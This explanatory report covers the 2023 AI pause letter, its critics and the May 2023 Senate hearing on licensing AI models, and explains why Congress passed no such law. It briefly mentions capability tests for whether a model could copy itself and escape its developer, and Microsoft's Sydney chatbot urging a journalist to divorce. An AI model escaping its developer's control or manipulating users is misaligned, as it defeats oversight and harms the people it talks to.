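# The 2023 AI pause letter and the Senate hearings on AI oversight: what they changed in Congress and why the momentum faded

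## Congress and AI before March 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In May OpenAI's chief executive suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government license the most capable models, and by the autumn a Democratic and a Republican senator had jointly proposed a licensing scheme. Congress never passed one, and by 2025 it was debating how to stop the states from regulating AI.

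Part of the explanation lies in AI and part in Congress, where most bills on any subject go nowhere.

### From hearing to signature

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 members and the Senate with 100. Each of its numbered two-year terms is also called a Congress. The 116th Congress covered 2019 and 2020, and the 118th covered 2023 and 2024. If a bill doesn't become law before the end of the Congress in which it was introduced, its supporters have to reintroduce it in a later one.

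*Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a report by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, the Congressional Research Service, describes the usual path of a bill, though many bills skip or repeat stages. Congress often first takes up a new subject at a hearing, where a committee questions invited witnesses, sometimes before any bill exists. Members and their staff draft a bill, a member introduces it, and it goes to the committee responsible for the subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, picks which ones the committee considers. The committee formally advances a bill through a markup, a session at which members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

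Even then the bill only joins a list, and many bills never leave it. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide what comes up, and a majority that holds together can pass a bill fairly quickly. The Senate is slower by design. No Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so opponents can filibuster it by continuing to talk or threatening to. Supporters can end a filibuster through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate waits two days of session, and if three-fifths of all senators (usually 60) vote in favor, at most 30 more hours of consideration remain. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass, but a bill with 55 supporters and 45 determined opponents never reaches that final vote. Opponents can also filibuster the motion to take up the bill, so supporters may have to find 60 votes twice and spend days of floor time on each attempt.

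The other chamber must then agree to exactly the same text, either by trading amendments or through a committee of negotiators from both chambers. Finally, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber and rarely succeeds, so in practice the president's views shape a bill well before it reaches the White House.

A congressional hearing can put testimony on the public record, teach members about a subject, and signal to colleagues and the press that a committee thinks the subject is worth its time. As the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) makes clear, committees do not have to base a bill on the testimony they hear or mark one up afterwards. A bill can also advance without a hearing. Legislative attention means the hearings, bills and speeches Congress gives a subject, as distinct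 from passing laws on it.

The best-known AI hearings of 2023 took place in the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, with Josh Hawley of Missouri as its senior Republican. Blumenthal and Hawley could call witnesses and write proposals, but only a full committee can report a bill to the Senate.

### Unanimous consent and must-pass bills

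Senators avoid the long procedure whenever they can, most often by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to set its rules aside, and if nobody objects, it does. The Senate can pass a bill this way without a recorded vote, but the Congressional Research Service explains that any one of the 100 senators can block the request by objecting. Often a senator only has to warn that they would object. If a leader hears the warning and never makes the request, people say that the senator has placed a "hold" on the bill. Supporters can still look for 60 votes and a free week on the calendar, but if the leadership does not regard the bill as urgent, an objection may be enough to stop it.

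The other route is to attach a measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress cannot easily let fail. The standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy each year. As of 2025, Congress had enacted one for 64 fiscal years in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and partly for that reason members use it to pass legislation that has little to do with defense. Thornberry (2021), writing in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, observed that the bill attracts issues that "cannot, or at least do not, pass Congress on their own." The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* records that the next one became law in December 2025 after passing the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, well above the 60 votes needed to end a Senate filibuster.

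AI legislation has depended on the annual defense bill more than legislation on most other subjects. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT has happened through that bill. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the December 2025 act. Many of them aim to speed up the adoption of AI, and others concern how the Pentagon governs its own use of it. Provisions in an early version of the bill may not become law, because the House and Senate negotiators who settle the final text can drop whatever they cannot agree on.

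### AI bills before ChatGPT

Members of Congress were writing bills about AI well before most voters had used a chatbot. The AI Index (2021), an annual statistical report from Stanford University, called the 116th Congress the most AI-focused in history and counted 173 pieces of legislation in 2019 and 2020 that dealt with AI or mentioned it. Bloomberg Government, which supplied the data, searched for AI keywords in everything members had introduced or passed, so a bill with one clause on machine learning would count as much as a bill entirely about AI. The search also found 70 committee reports and 243 Congressional Research Service reports. The combined total was more than three times that of the previous Congress, but half of it consisted of the research reports.

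In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service overview, Harris (2023) counted only bills that focused on AI or had provisions that did, and found at least 75 in the 117th Congress of 2021 and 2022, six of which became law. The drop from 173 to 75 probably reflects the stricter criteria more than any loss of interest.

The laws that passed mostly governed the federal government's own work on AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 arguably the most expansive. It created an office and an interagency committee to coordinate federal AI work, set up an advisory committee, and backed a network of research institutes. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the White House budget office to tell agencies how to adopt AI and limit bias in it. A 2022 law, the Advancing American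 AI Act, required agencies outside the Defense Department to keep lists of what they used AI for. None gave a regulator broad authority over companies that build or sell AI. Two of the three passed inside defense bills and the other inside a spending bill, a common route for AI legislation. Of the hundreds of AI bills that members had introduced since 2017, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions in defense or spending acts.

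The public barely noticed these provisions because they didn't require any company to change a product or give consumers any new rights. They were also deep inside enormous bills about other subjects, and Thornberry points out that the defense bill usually draws less attention than more controversial legislation. The technology was also hard to see. At the Judiciary subcommittee's first AI hearing in May 2023, Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, reminded colleagues that people had long used AI in the autocorrect and suggested replies on their phones (printed record in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Few people would have thought of autocorrect as something for Congress to regulate.

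### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, using methods that were already several years old. Harris attributes the sudden spread of such tools to the steady improvement of the models since 2017, combined with their open availability to the public in late 2022. Anyone, including legislators, could now type a request in ordinary English and get back an essay or computer code.

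On 26 January 2023 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a resolution urging Congress to focus on AI. ChatGPT had written the text from a short prompt, and his office's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) presented it as a first in the history of Congress. The resolution was a stunt, but Lieu also published an op-ed that week calling for regulation. Few members were interested in AI. Semafor's *The members of Congress trying to prevent AI-pocalypse* described a group that weighed in informally when AI came up in committees and was trying to recruit members, place knowledgeable staff and educate everyone else. Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, blamed much of the delay in regulating technology on lawmakers' "technological illiteracy."

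OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. It could work with images as well as text, and the pace looked startling to outsiders. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators in May that the company had spent well over six months on GPT-4 after finishing its training, so the model already existed when ChatGPT was released. GPT-4's separate effect on Congress is difficult to isolate because the pause letter came only eight days later. It did make proposals about "advanced AI" easier to specify, since they could at least refer to systems beyond a product that people could name.

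Hawley said at the opening of the May hearing that the subcommittee could not have held it a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness." Bill counts also suggest that public awareness mattered. By June 2023, Harris had found at least 40 AI bills in the new Congress, none of which had become law. That was more than half the total for the previous two years, in about a quarter of the time. But members tend to introduce bills early in a term, and some of the 40 came after the letter, so the comparison somewhat overstates ChatGPT's effect.

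Not everyone who was paying attention wanted fast rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who later chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force, told ABC News in mid-March that Congress could not "regulate without understanding what we're doing" and risked stifling something very beneficial. His office's *Lawmakers research AI to help better legislate tech* (2023) carried the remark five days before the pause letter's date.

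### Privacy and social media

When senators explained in 2023 why they wanted to act early on AI, they kept returning to two things Congress had not done.

Congress had never passed a comprehensive privacy law. Federal statutes cover particular kinds of data, such as medical records, but no general law governs what companies may collect about people and how they may use it. The nearest attempt, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, cleared a House committee in July 2022 by 53 votes to 2 but never got a floor vote. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told the May 2023 hearing that Congress still lacked this foundation of privacy law, including preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, added that Congress had failed on data privacy even though industry had been asking for regulation. AI companies were about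 to ask for regulation too.

The other failure concerned social media. Section 230, passed in 1996, shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, then the senior Republican on the full Judiciary Committee, compared this to letting people sue whoever slandered them on a billboard but not the billboard's owner. He said that a mother whose child died after being bullied on an app had no case, even if the company had promised to prevent bullying and ignored her calls. Dick Durbin of Illinois, the committee's Democratic chairman, said that the government had meant to give a new industry room to develop, and that he was unhappy with the outcome. Congress had not replaced the shield with general rules for the platforms. The week before the hearing, Durbin's committee had unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children online, a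 problem he said had waited almost two decades for attention. The bills still had to pass the full Senate and the House.

Blumenthal told the hearing that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to do so on AI before the threats became real. Bloomberg Government's *What to Know in Washington* (2023) reported that week that lawmakers of both parties agreed on the need to regulate AI but worried about bungling it, given Congress's poor record. That record could also suggest that whatever had stopped the earlier laws would stop an AI law too. Durbin came close to this view when he said that the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down."

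### Party control from 2023

The November 2022 elections divided control of Congress for 2023 and 2024. Democrats held the Senate, with 51 seats counting the independents who sided with them, and Republicans held the House. Blumenthal therefore chaired the AI hearings instead of Hawley, and no AI bill could become law without votes from both parties.

In January 2025 Republicans took control of both chambers, and Donald Trump returned to the White House. Republicans replaced Democrats as chairs of the Senate committees. By October the *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) from BGR Group, a Washington lobbying firm, listed Ted Cruz of Texas as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee and Brett Guthrie of Kentucky as chair of House Energy and Commerce. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so they still needed at least seven votes from outside the party to overcome a filibuster.

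## The pause letter: what it asked, who signed and how it was received

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter of about 600 words from the Future of Life Institute, said that AI systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and that the companies building them were in an "out-of-control race" to develop systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether society should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, and whether it should automate away all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace people, and risk losing control of civilization. The letter said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions, and that developers should build powerful AI only once they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable.

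The institute's letter also cited OpenAI in support of a pause. The company had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The letter responded, "That point is now."

### What the institute asked for

The institute proposed that all AI labs immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every key actor. If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Companies could still have sold and improved their existing systems, and most AI research would have continued, because only a few companies could train anything larger than GPT-4.

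Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out that the letter did not define a model's "power" or provide a method of verification. The institute answered the first point in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it had used for GPT-4, so anyone setting the threshold would have needed either the company's cooperation or an outside estimate.

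The institute wanted the labs and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing whether developers followed them. Any system that complied should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt," the standard of proof in a criminal trial. This is much stricter than the precedent in the letter's footnote, an OECD principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk." Nobody in 2023 knew how to show that a large language model met the stricter standard, so a lab that took the wording literally might have had to pause for much longer than six months.

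The letter's list of government measures mattered more to Congress. Developers, the institute wrote, should help policymakers to speed up work on

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and similar tools, to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
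- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

The pause was meant to allow time for this work. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had advised on the text, said that the technology was moving fast and governments slowly, and that developers therefore had to stop "so that, in a sense, regulation can catch up" (quoted in Sharma, 2025).

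### Policymaking in the Pause

Three weeks after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute turned the letter's list into advice for legislators. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) makes seven recommendations, nearly all of which expand on items in the letter. The institute dropped the letter's item about coping with economic and political disruption.

Two of the seven recommendations together come close to licensing, which would require a company to get government permission to develop or release certain models. First, accredited outside auditors would have to certify general-purpose systems, and others trained with large amounts of computing power, before a company could deploy them. Second, governments would require a risk assessment before granting access to large amounts of specialized computing power, so the assessment would take place before a model was trained. To enforce this,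 governments would monitor data centers, require sellers of chips and cloud computing to know who their customers were, and regulate chips so that their built-in software could alert regulators to an unauthorized training run. The institute chose to control computing power because it is easier to measure than talent, data or algorithms, and because few companies supply the chips.

The United States had nothing comparable. It relied mainly on a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The Future of Life Institute complained that a company following the framework could "accept" the risks it created for everyone else.

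The institute borrowed its design for the new agency from the economist Anton Korinek. The agency would set the threshold at which a system came under its oversight, require companies to assess their systems' impact, and have the power to act on the results. The institute mentioned Ted Lieu's plan for a commission on AI as a step in this direction. It also wanted developers of general-purpose systems to face strict liability, so that an injured person would not have to prove negligence, and joint liability with the companies that deployed their models.

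The remaining proposals were less contentious. Governments would require developers to watermark their models, a response to the leak of Meta's LLaMA in early March. They would spend at least a quarter of any new national AI lab's resources on safety, a field in which only about 100 people worldwide worked full time, according to the estimate the institute used. They would also pass "bot-or-not" laws requiring that people be told when they were talking to a machine.

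The institute conceded that governments might not achieve all this within six months. Congress usually takes much longer to pass such laws. Even the 2022 privacy bill had failed despite almost no opposition in committee, and the institute was asking for an agency, a liability law and controls on computing power. It listed its aims but supplied no legislative text, so a member who liked the ideas would still have had to draft the bill.

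### Who signed, and how many

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with experts including Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus, and the 2020 presidential candidate Andrew Yang. A copy of the letter that the institute made on 5 May lists the most prominent signatories, including three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the head of Stability AI, a smaller developer. That list includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic and no sitting member of Congress.

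Early counts of the letter's signatures differ widely. The letter is dated 22 March but was still under embargo then, and Kahn reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March. Two days later, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000, which probably included names the institute had not yet checked. That same week, Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* put the figure at more than 2,000. The institute's count was 27,565 on 5 May, and Marcus gave senators a figure of about 27,000 later that month. By August 2026 the count had reached 31,810, only about 4,200 more than in early May 2023, so most people who signed did so in the first six weeks.

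PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relayed reports of fake signatures from Xi Jinping and from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the pause. The institute said that someone had shared the embargoed letter on social media and pranksters had added names before it was ready. It then introduced a verification process. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* called the episode an embarrassment for a group worried about AI-powered deception, though its headline showed some sympathy for the cause.

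For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology writing for a course, asked some of the letter's earliest signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, and nearly every early signatory connected with their university. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people.

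Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears, and many were more worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, and engineers releasing products they didn't understand. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Some also hoped to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down.

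None of them thought the free market could be trusted with AI, but they agreed on little else about regulation. Perilli wanted scrutiny of training data and methods without stopping OpenAI or anyone else. Vardi and two others raised the possibility of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. The sample is small and self-selected, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge its bias. Still, if even a sizable minority of the 30,000 signatories thought this way, a legislator could not have read the signatures as 30,000 votes for a pause, let alone for any particular bill.

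### Hype and present harms

Some of the angriest criticism came from researchers whose work the institute had cited. The first work listed in the letter's footnotes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper about the risks of ever-larger language models. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote it, objected on Twitter that those risks were about the concentration of power in human hands, the reproduction of systems of oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments, and had never been about AI becoming too powerful.

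On 31 March Emily Bender and her co-authors Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, Fox Business reported. They said the harms come from the acts of people and corporations, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

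The institute replied that it also cared about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, had backed measures against such harms in Europe and the United States, and saw no need to choose between the two sets of problems. That is a fair answer to the charge of indifference, but it doesn't address the complaint that describing a chatbot as the forerunner of a superhuman mind is hype that makes its maker look more important. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suspected for this reason that the letter would benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. On hype, the institute could say only that it assumed AI matching the best humans at almost any task was possible and might arrive sooner than many expected, and it admitted that it might be wrong.

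*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings about extinction push other problems out of people's minds. In three preregistered online experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were. People worried much more about the immediate harms than the existential ones. Reading about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about bias or misinformation.

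The public doesn't seem to have a fixed amount of worry, as the simplest version of the distraction argument assumes. But a congressional committee does have a fixed number of days for hearings, and a day used for superintelligence can't be used for hiring algorithms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, makes a similar distinction, noting that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

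### Too little, or unworkable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about superhuman AI for about two decades, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for *TIME* that week, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by military means. Nate Soares, the institute's executive director, did sign the letter.

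The letter's supporters largely conceded that six months was not enough time, but they defended the pause as a first step. The institute wrote in its FAQs that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months." Bengio told a press conference that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere," according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. Yudkowsky objected that a first step of this size made little sense if the danger was as great as the letter implied.

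LeCun and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had helped launch Google's deep-learning research, opposed the pause for different reasons in an online conversation in April. In the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism." He argued that governments should regulate AI products that reach the public, as they do drugs, cars and airplanes, but that regulating research would only reduce the knowledge that could make the technology safer. He thought it was premature to worry about controlling superhuman systems when nobody yet knew how they would be designed, and compared it to designing seatbelts before anyone had built a car.

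In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng argued that the labs would never pause voluntarily and that a government order would be worse, because it would damage competition and innovation. He also thought a pause would delay useful applications in fields like education and health care. He believed artificial general intelligence (AI able to do almost anything a person can) was still decades away, so he doubted that six months would make much difference. Bill Gates and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also opposed the pause, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023).

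The argument about six months depends entirely on the forecast for general intelligence. Half a year is negligible if it is fifty years away, but a tenth of the time available if it is five. The argument also leaves aside the propaganda and job losses mentioned in the letter, which did not require general intelligence. On feasibility, the institute replied that the labs probably wanted a pause themselves but feared losing ground, so a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. To those who worried that other countries would catch up, it answered that six months was too short for that. Ng's prediction proved more accurate, at least about voluntary action.

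The more important disagreement for lawmakers was over LeCun's distinction between research and products, which he blurred himself. He said in the same conversation that OpenAI was no longer doing research but developing products, and that some regulation of products was "not necessarily a bad thing." The institute wanted controls to begin before training, because a dangerous system would already exist by the time a company had a product to inspect. LeCun would have waited for a small-scale release to reveal real harm and then corrected it, which is roughly how cars and aircraft became safer. That approach works well if the worst failures of AI are like car crashes, but badly if one failure could be irreversible, which LeCun and Ng thought implausible and the institute did not.

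Critics in both camps still liked some of the government measures the letter proposed. The Stochastic Parrots response to the letter endorsed watermarking. Ng called transparency, auditing and more public money for safety research "constructive proposals." The pause, which got most of the headlines, was the part of the letter that its expert critics liked least.

### Musk and the question of motives

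Other critics asked who stood to gain from a pause. Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and had been its biggest initial donor, but he left its board in 2018 and later criticized its turn toward profit and its deal with Microsoft. The Musk Foundation was also the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, when it gave about €3.5 million (then about $4.2 million), according to PC Gamer. Another signatory, Emad Mostaque, ran Stability AI, a competitor of OpenAI. A six-month pause would have left OpenAI in the lead, but it would also have given its competitors time to catch up.

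The institute could point out that Musk had not written the letter. The donations don't show that he influenced its contents, and a desire to hobble OpenAI hardly explains why Bengio or more than 1,500 professors signed. But although Musk's signature brought the letter much of its publicity, it also made that motive easy to suspect. The suspicion looked more reasonable after he announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

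### What the public thought

Polls from 2023 found that more Americans supported a pause than opposed one, though the size of the majority depended on the question. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) cites a YouGov poll from 3 April, in which 69% of US adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, asked about 2,400 adults in more neutral terms and estimated that 51% would support a pause and 25% would oppose it.

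Many people supported going further than a pause. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in a 2023 survey of US adults, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. However, it is easy to agree with a pollster, and these questions didn't measure how much people cared about AI compared with inflation or health care. A member of Congress could correctly conclude from such numbers that it was politically safe to support AI regulation and fairly safe to ignore it.

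### What the labs did

No leading lab announced a pause. On the day the letter made the news, an Anthropic spokesperson told *Fortune* that it was helpful for people to begin debating different approaches to safety, and pointed to an earlier company blog post. In May Google said it was training Gemini, which it later presented as its rival to GPT-4. By the end of that month the institute saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown," as it wrote in *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023).

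OpenAI's conduct is harder to classify. Altman told senators in May that the company was not then training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the following six months. That resembles what the letter asked for, but OpenAI did not present it as a response to the letter, nobody outside the company verified it, and it did not bind anyone else. OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for a long time after training it, so a gap before the next large run may have been ordinary scheduling. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought the companies had slowed down, but that it was impossible to know.

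By the time the six months were up, the institute and its best-known supporters had largely stopped appealing to the companies. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute asked for mandatory registration of large concentrations of computing power and for rigorous audits. It also asked for licenses, a word it had avoided in April. Developers would need a license to deploy a powerful system, and would get one only by proving that the system was safe, secure and ethical. A month later, the institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in an open letter whose title called for "AI Licensing for a Better Future."

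The signatories disagreed about how the six months had gone. Bengio saw "great openness to dialogue" among governments, and the political theorist Danielle Allen was relieved at how quickly public officials had stepped up. "No new laws have passed," Marcus said, and no major company had committed to being transparent about its training data. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the institute, said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. He found the response "mindblowing," and by that measure the letter had succeeded. In October, Bengio, fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and 22 other experts published a paper with more specific demands. TIME reported that they wanted large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safe and ethical use.

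In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, looked back on the letter a year later. He wrote that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up." He credited governments with a flurry of activity, listing President Biden's executive order on AI, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Union's AI Act. His list of achievements did not mention Congress. He concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside," meaning by lawmakers.

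### Two later statements

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing was easy for them because the statement contained no threshold, no deadline and no request that a company stop doing anything.

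As a result, the extinction statement attracted many people whose absence from the pause letter had been most conspicuous, which made extinction harder to dismiss as a worry of outsiders. But it gave legislators even less to act on than the letter had. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why companies would keep releasing and improving a technology they feared so gravely. She noted that people could put the brakes on AI, unlike a tsunami. The statement also renewed the dispute over present harms. In June, researchers at a conference on fairness and accountability published a reply that focused on AI's current effects, and two former White House advisers signed it, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

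The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, dated September 2025, instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The statement had 134,015 signatures on the institute's site in August 2026, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

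This was a much stronger demand than the one in 2023. It had no fixed end date, which addressed Yudkowsky's and Ng's objection that six months would achieve little, and "prohibition" implied a law, whereas the pause letter had first asked for voluntary restraint. It was also easier for ordinary users of AI to accept, since it did not obviously affect any product on sale. But it was hard to decide when the prohibition would start to apply. A regulator could in principle have found out how much computing power had gone into GPT-4, but superintelligence did not yet exist, so a legislator who wanted to ban its development would first have to say which models already in training counted as steps toward it.

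## The hearing of 16 May 2023: Altman, Marcus and Montgomery

Just under eight weeks after the date on the pause letter, the Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Blumenthal began by playing a recording of what sounded like his own voice warning that technology had outpaced regulation. He then explained that software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the voice, and that ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. He said listeners might find it funny, but he kept wondering what would have happened if he had asked ChatGPT to endorse Ukraine's surrender and it had done so.

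Blumenthal said this was the first in a series of hearings "intended to write the rules of AI." According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, 13 of the committee's 21 members attended, including nine of the subcommittee's 11. Durbin and Graham were among the four from outside the subcommittee. Blumenthal remarked on the turnout, and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat who wasn't on the subcommittee, said he had sat through the whole hearing, which lasted nearly three hours.

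Fortune (2023) reported that Altman dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before the hearing, and that several told CNBC his comments had impressed them. During the hearing, Blumenthal and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, mentioned earlier private conversations with him. The mood was unusually friendly for a technology executive's appearance before Congress. Durbin said he could not recall another time when large companies had come to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them."

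But the witnesses disagreed about what Congress should regulate. Altman wanted rules for the most capable models, Marcus for products about to reach very large numbers of people, and Montgomery for particular uses of AI.

### Altman's licensing agency

In his opening statement, Altman suggested that the government might require licensing and testing for the development and release of AI models "above a threshold of capabilities." John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific reforms they would make as king or queen for a day.

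Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could revoke licenses and would enforce safety standards. The standards would center on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. A model would have to pass these tests before its developer could release it. Altman would also require audits by independent experts, so that the company and the agency would not be the only judges of whether a model had passed.

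Graham had already reached much the same idea by comparing AI to nuclear power. Nobody can build a nuclear plant without a license from a commission, which also governs the construction. He thought companies would have a strong reason to behave well if an agency could put them out of business, and Altman agreed.

Altman's licensing proposal was narrower than this exchange suggested. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without licensing. Altman agreed and said he wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which he said might take a long time, rather than for what models could already do. In his written answers of 22 June, *Questions for the Record* (2023), he supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models," meaning those likely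 to surpass models that developers had already shown to be safe. OpenAI regarded GPT-4 as safe enough to sell, so under this wording it could probably have kept selling all its 2023 products without a license.

Altman also wanted international standards, and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. He thought the United States could take the lead because it had power over the leading companies and because the chips needed to train the largest models were in limited supply. The Future of Life Institute had reasoned similarly in April, when it proposed controls on computing power.

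### Marcus's review before release

Marcus explained that Microsoft's release of a chatbot known as Sydney had turned him from technical writing to policy. In February 2023 Sydney had advised a journalist to get a divorce. Earlier chatbots had disappeared from the market after they misbehaved, and Marcus said he would have withdrawn Sydney temporarily, but Microsoft kept it available. He concluded that even if Altman's values were good, other people could buy a company like OpenAI and do what they liked with it.

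Marcus told Kennedy he would start with a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for new medicines. If a company was going to introduce a product to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." The company would have to argue that the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outsiders would examine its argument. He also wanted a nimble agency to monitor products after release and order recalls, and public funding for research into AI that was more trustworthy and could reason about its own conduct.

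Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, explained that requirements would grow with the number of people exposed. A small research release might need only simple registration. Examiners could demand more data and further safeguards for a large one, much as regulators do in clinical trials. He also proposed licensing and watermarking deployed systems so that investigators could trace harm to the company responsible.

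Graham asked Altman and Marcus in quick succession whether they wanted an agency, and both said yes, but their agencies would have regulated different things. Marcus's review would have covered a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT, however limited its abilities. It might have missed a far more capable model that a company used only internally, although such a model was close to the danger described in the pause letter. Altman's license would have covered the development of the internal model but probably not the popular chatbot.

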